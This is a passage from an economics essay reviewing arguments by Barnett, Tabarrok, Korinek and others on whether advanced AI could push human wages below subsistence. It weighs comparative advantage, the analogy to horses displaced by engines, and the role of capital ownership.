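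Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage shows people can gain from trade, but not that they gain enough to feed themselves. When people compete only with people, wages can't stay below the cost of survival, because the workforce would shrink and employers would have to pay more. With AI, wages could stay below that level, because companies can keep adding AI workers as long as each brings in more money than it costs to run. AI could also raise the price of food by competing for land and energy.

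Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He acknowledges that these are guesses and expects faster innovation to hold wages up for many years after AI can do all work. He is still right to object that an economy could have full employment with wages nobody can live on.

Tabarrok largely accepted the point a month after his first essay, in *What About The Horses?* (2025). He wrote that incomes had risen mainly because technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers, not because of comparative advantage. This explains the history better, and it fits the years after 1990, when saving rebuilt the capital available to each worker. It is also less reassuring about AI, because savers can now buy AI workers instead of capital for human workers to use. In *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek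 argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past, he says, because people were the bottleneck.

### What about the horses?

Horses also had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived, but farmers and carriers stopped using them anyway, and their numbers collapsed. Tabarrok's second essay gives several reasons why people should do better.

He mainly argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at every task. AI's lead over people varies much more across tasks. It might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists, so people could specialize where the gap is smallest. He notes that even workers with and without a degree are imperfect substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of just under 2. If the elasticity between people and AI were that low, more AI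 would raise wages in the simple growth model.

The estimate comes from comparing groups of people, though, so it is weak evidence about machines that could do both groups' jobs. Engines' advantage over horses also varied by task. A horse can graze, find its own way home and produce more horses, none of which an engine can do. Owners switched anyway, because for nearly every job they had, running an engine was cheaper than feeding a horse. Differences in relative ability will protect human wages only if some valuable work remains that AI can't do for less than the lowest wage a person can live on.

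Tabarrok also points out that horses can't use new technology. Farmers with tractors earn a good living despite low food prices because each of them produces so much more. People do differ from horses in this way, but a farmer benefits only if the tractor needs a driver. Tabarrok expects people to move up to managing AI systems, much as a professor runs a research lab. That would work as long as AI systems are worse than people at management.

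He recognizes two ways his argument could fail. Robots might improve quickly while AI's intelligence stagnates, which would make machines more like human workers without producing much growth. People might also come to spend most of their income on something only AI can supply, such as status goods in a virtual world.

His remaining argument is that people own the machines and can spend the proceeds on one another. Nobody spent the savings from tractors on services that horses could provide. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run a company that aims to automate work, also stress ownership in *Life after work* (2025) but reach a different conclusion about wages. They expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. A person with no investments would have to rely on government benefits,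 family or charity.
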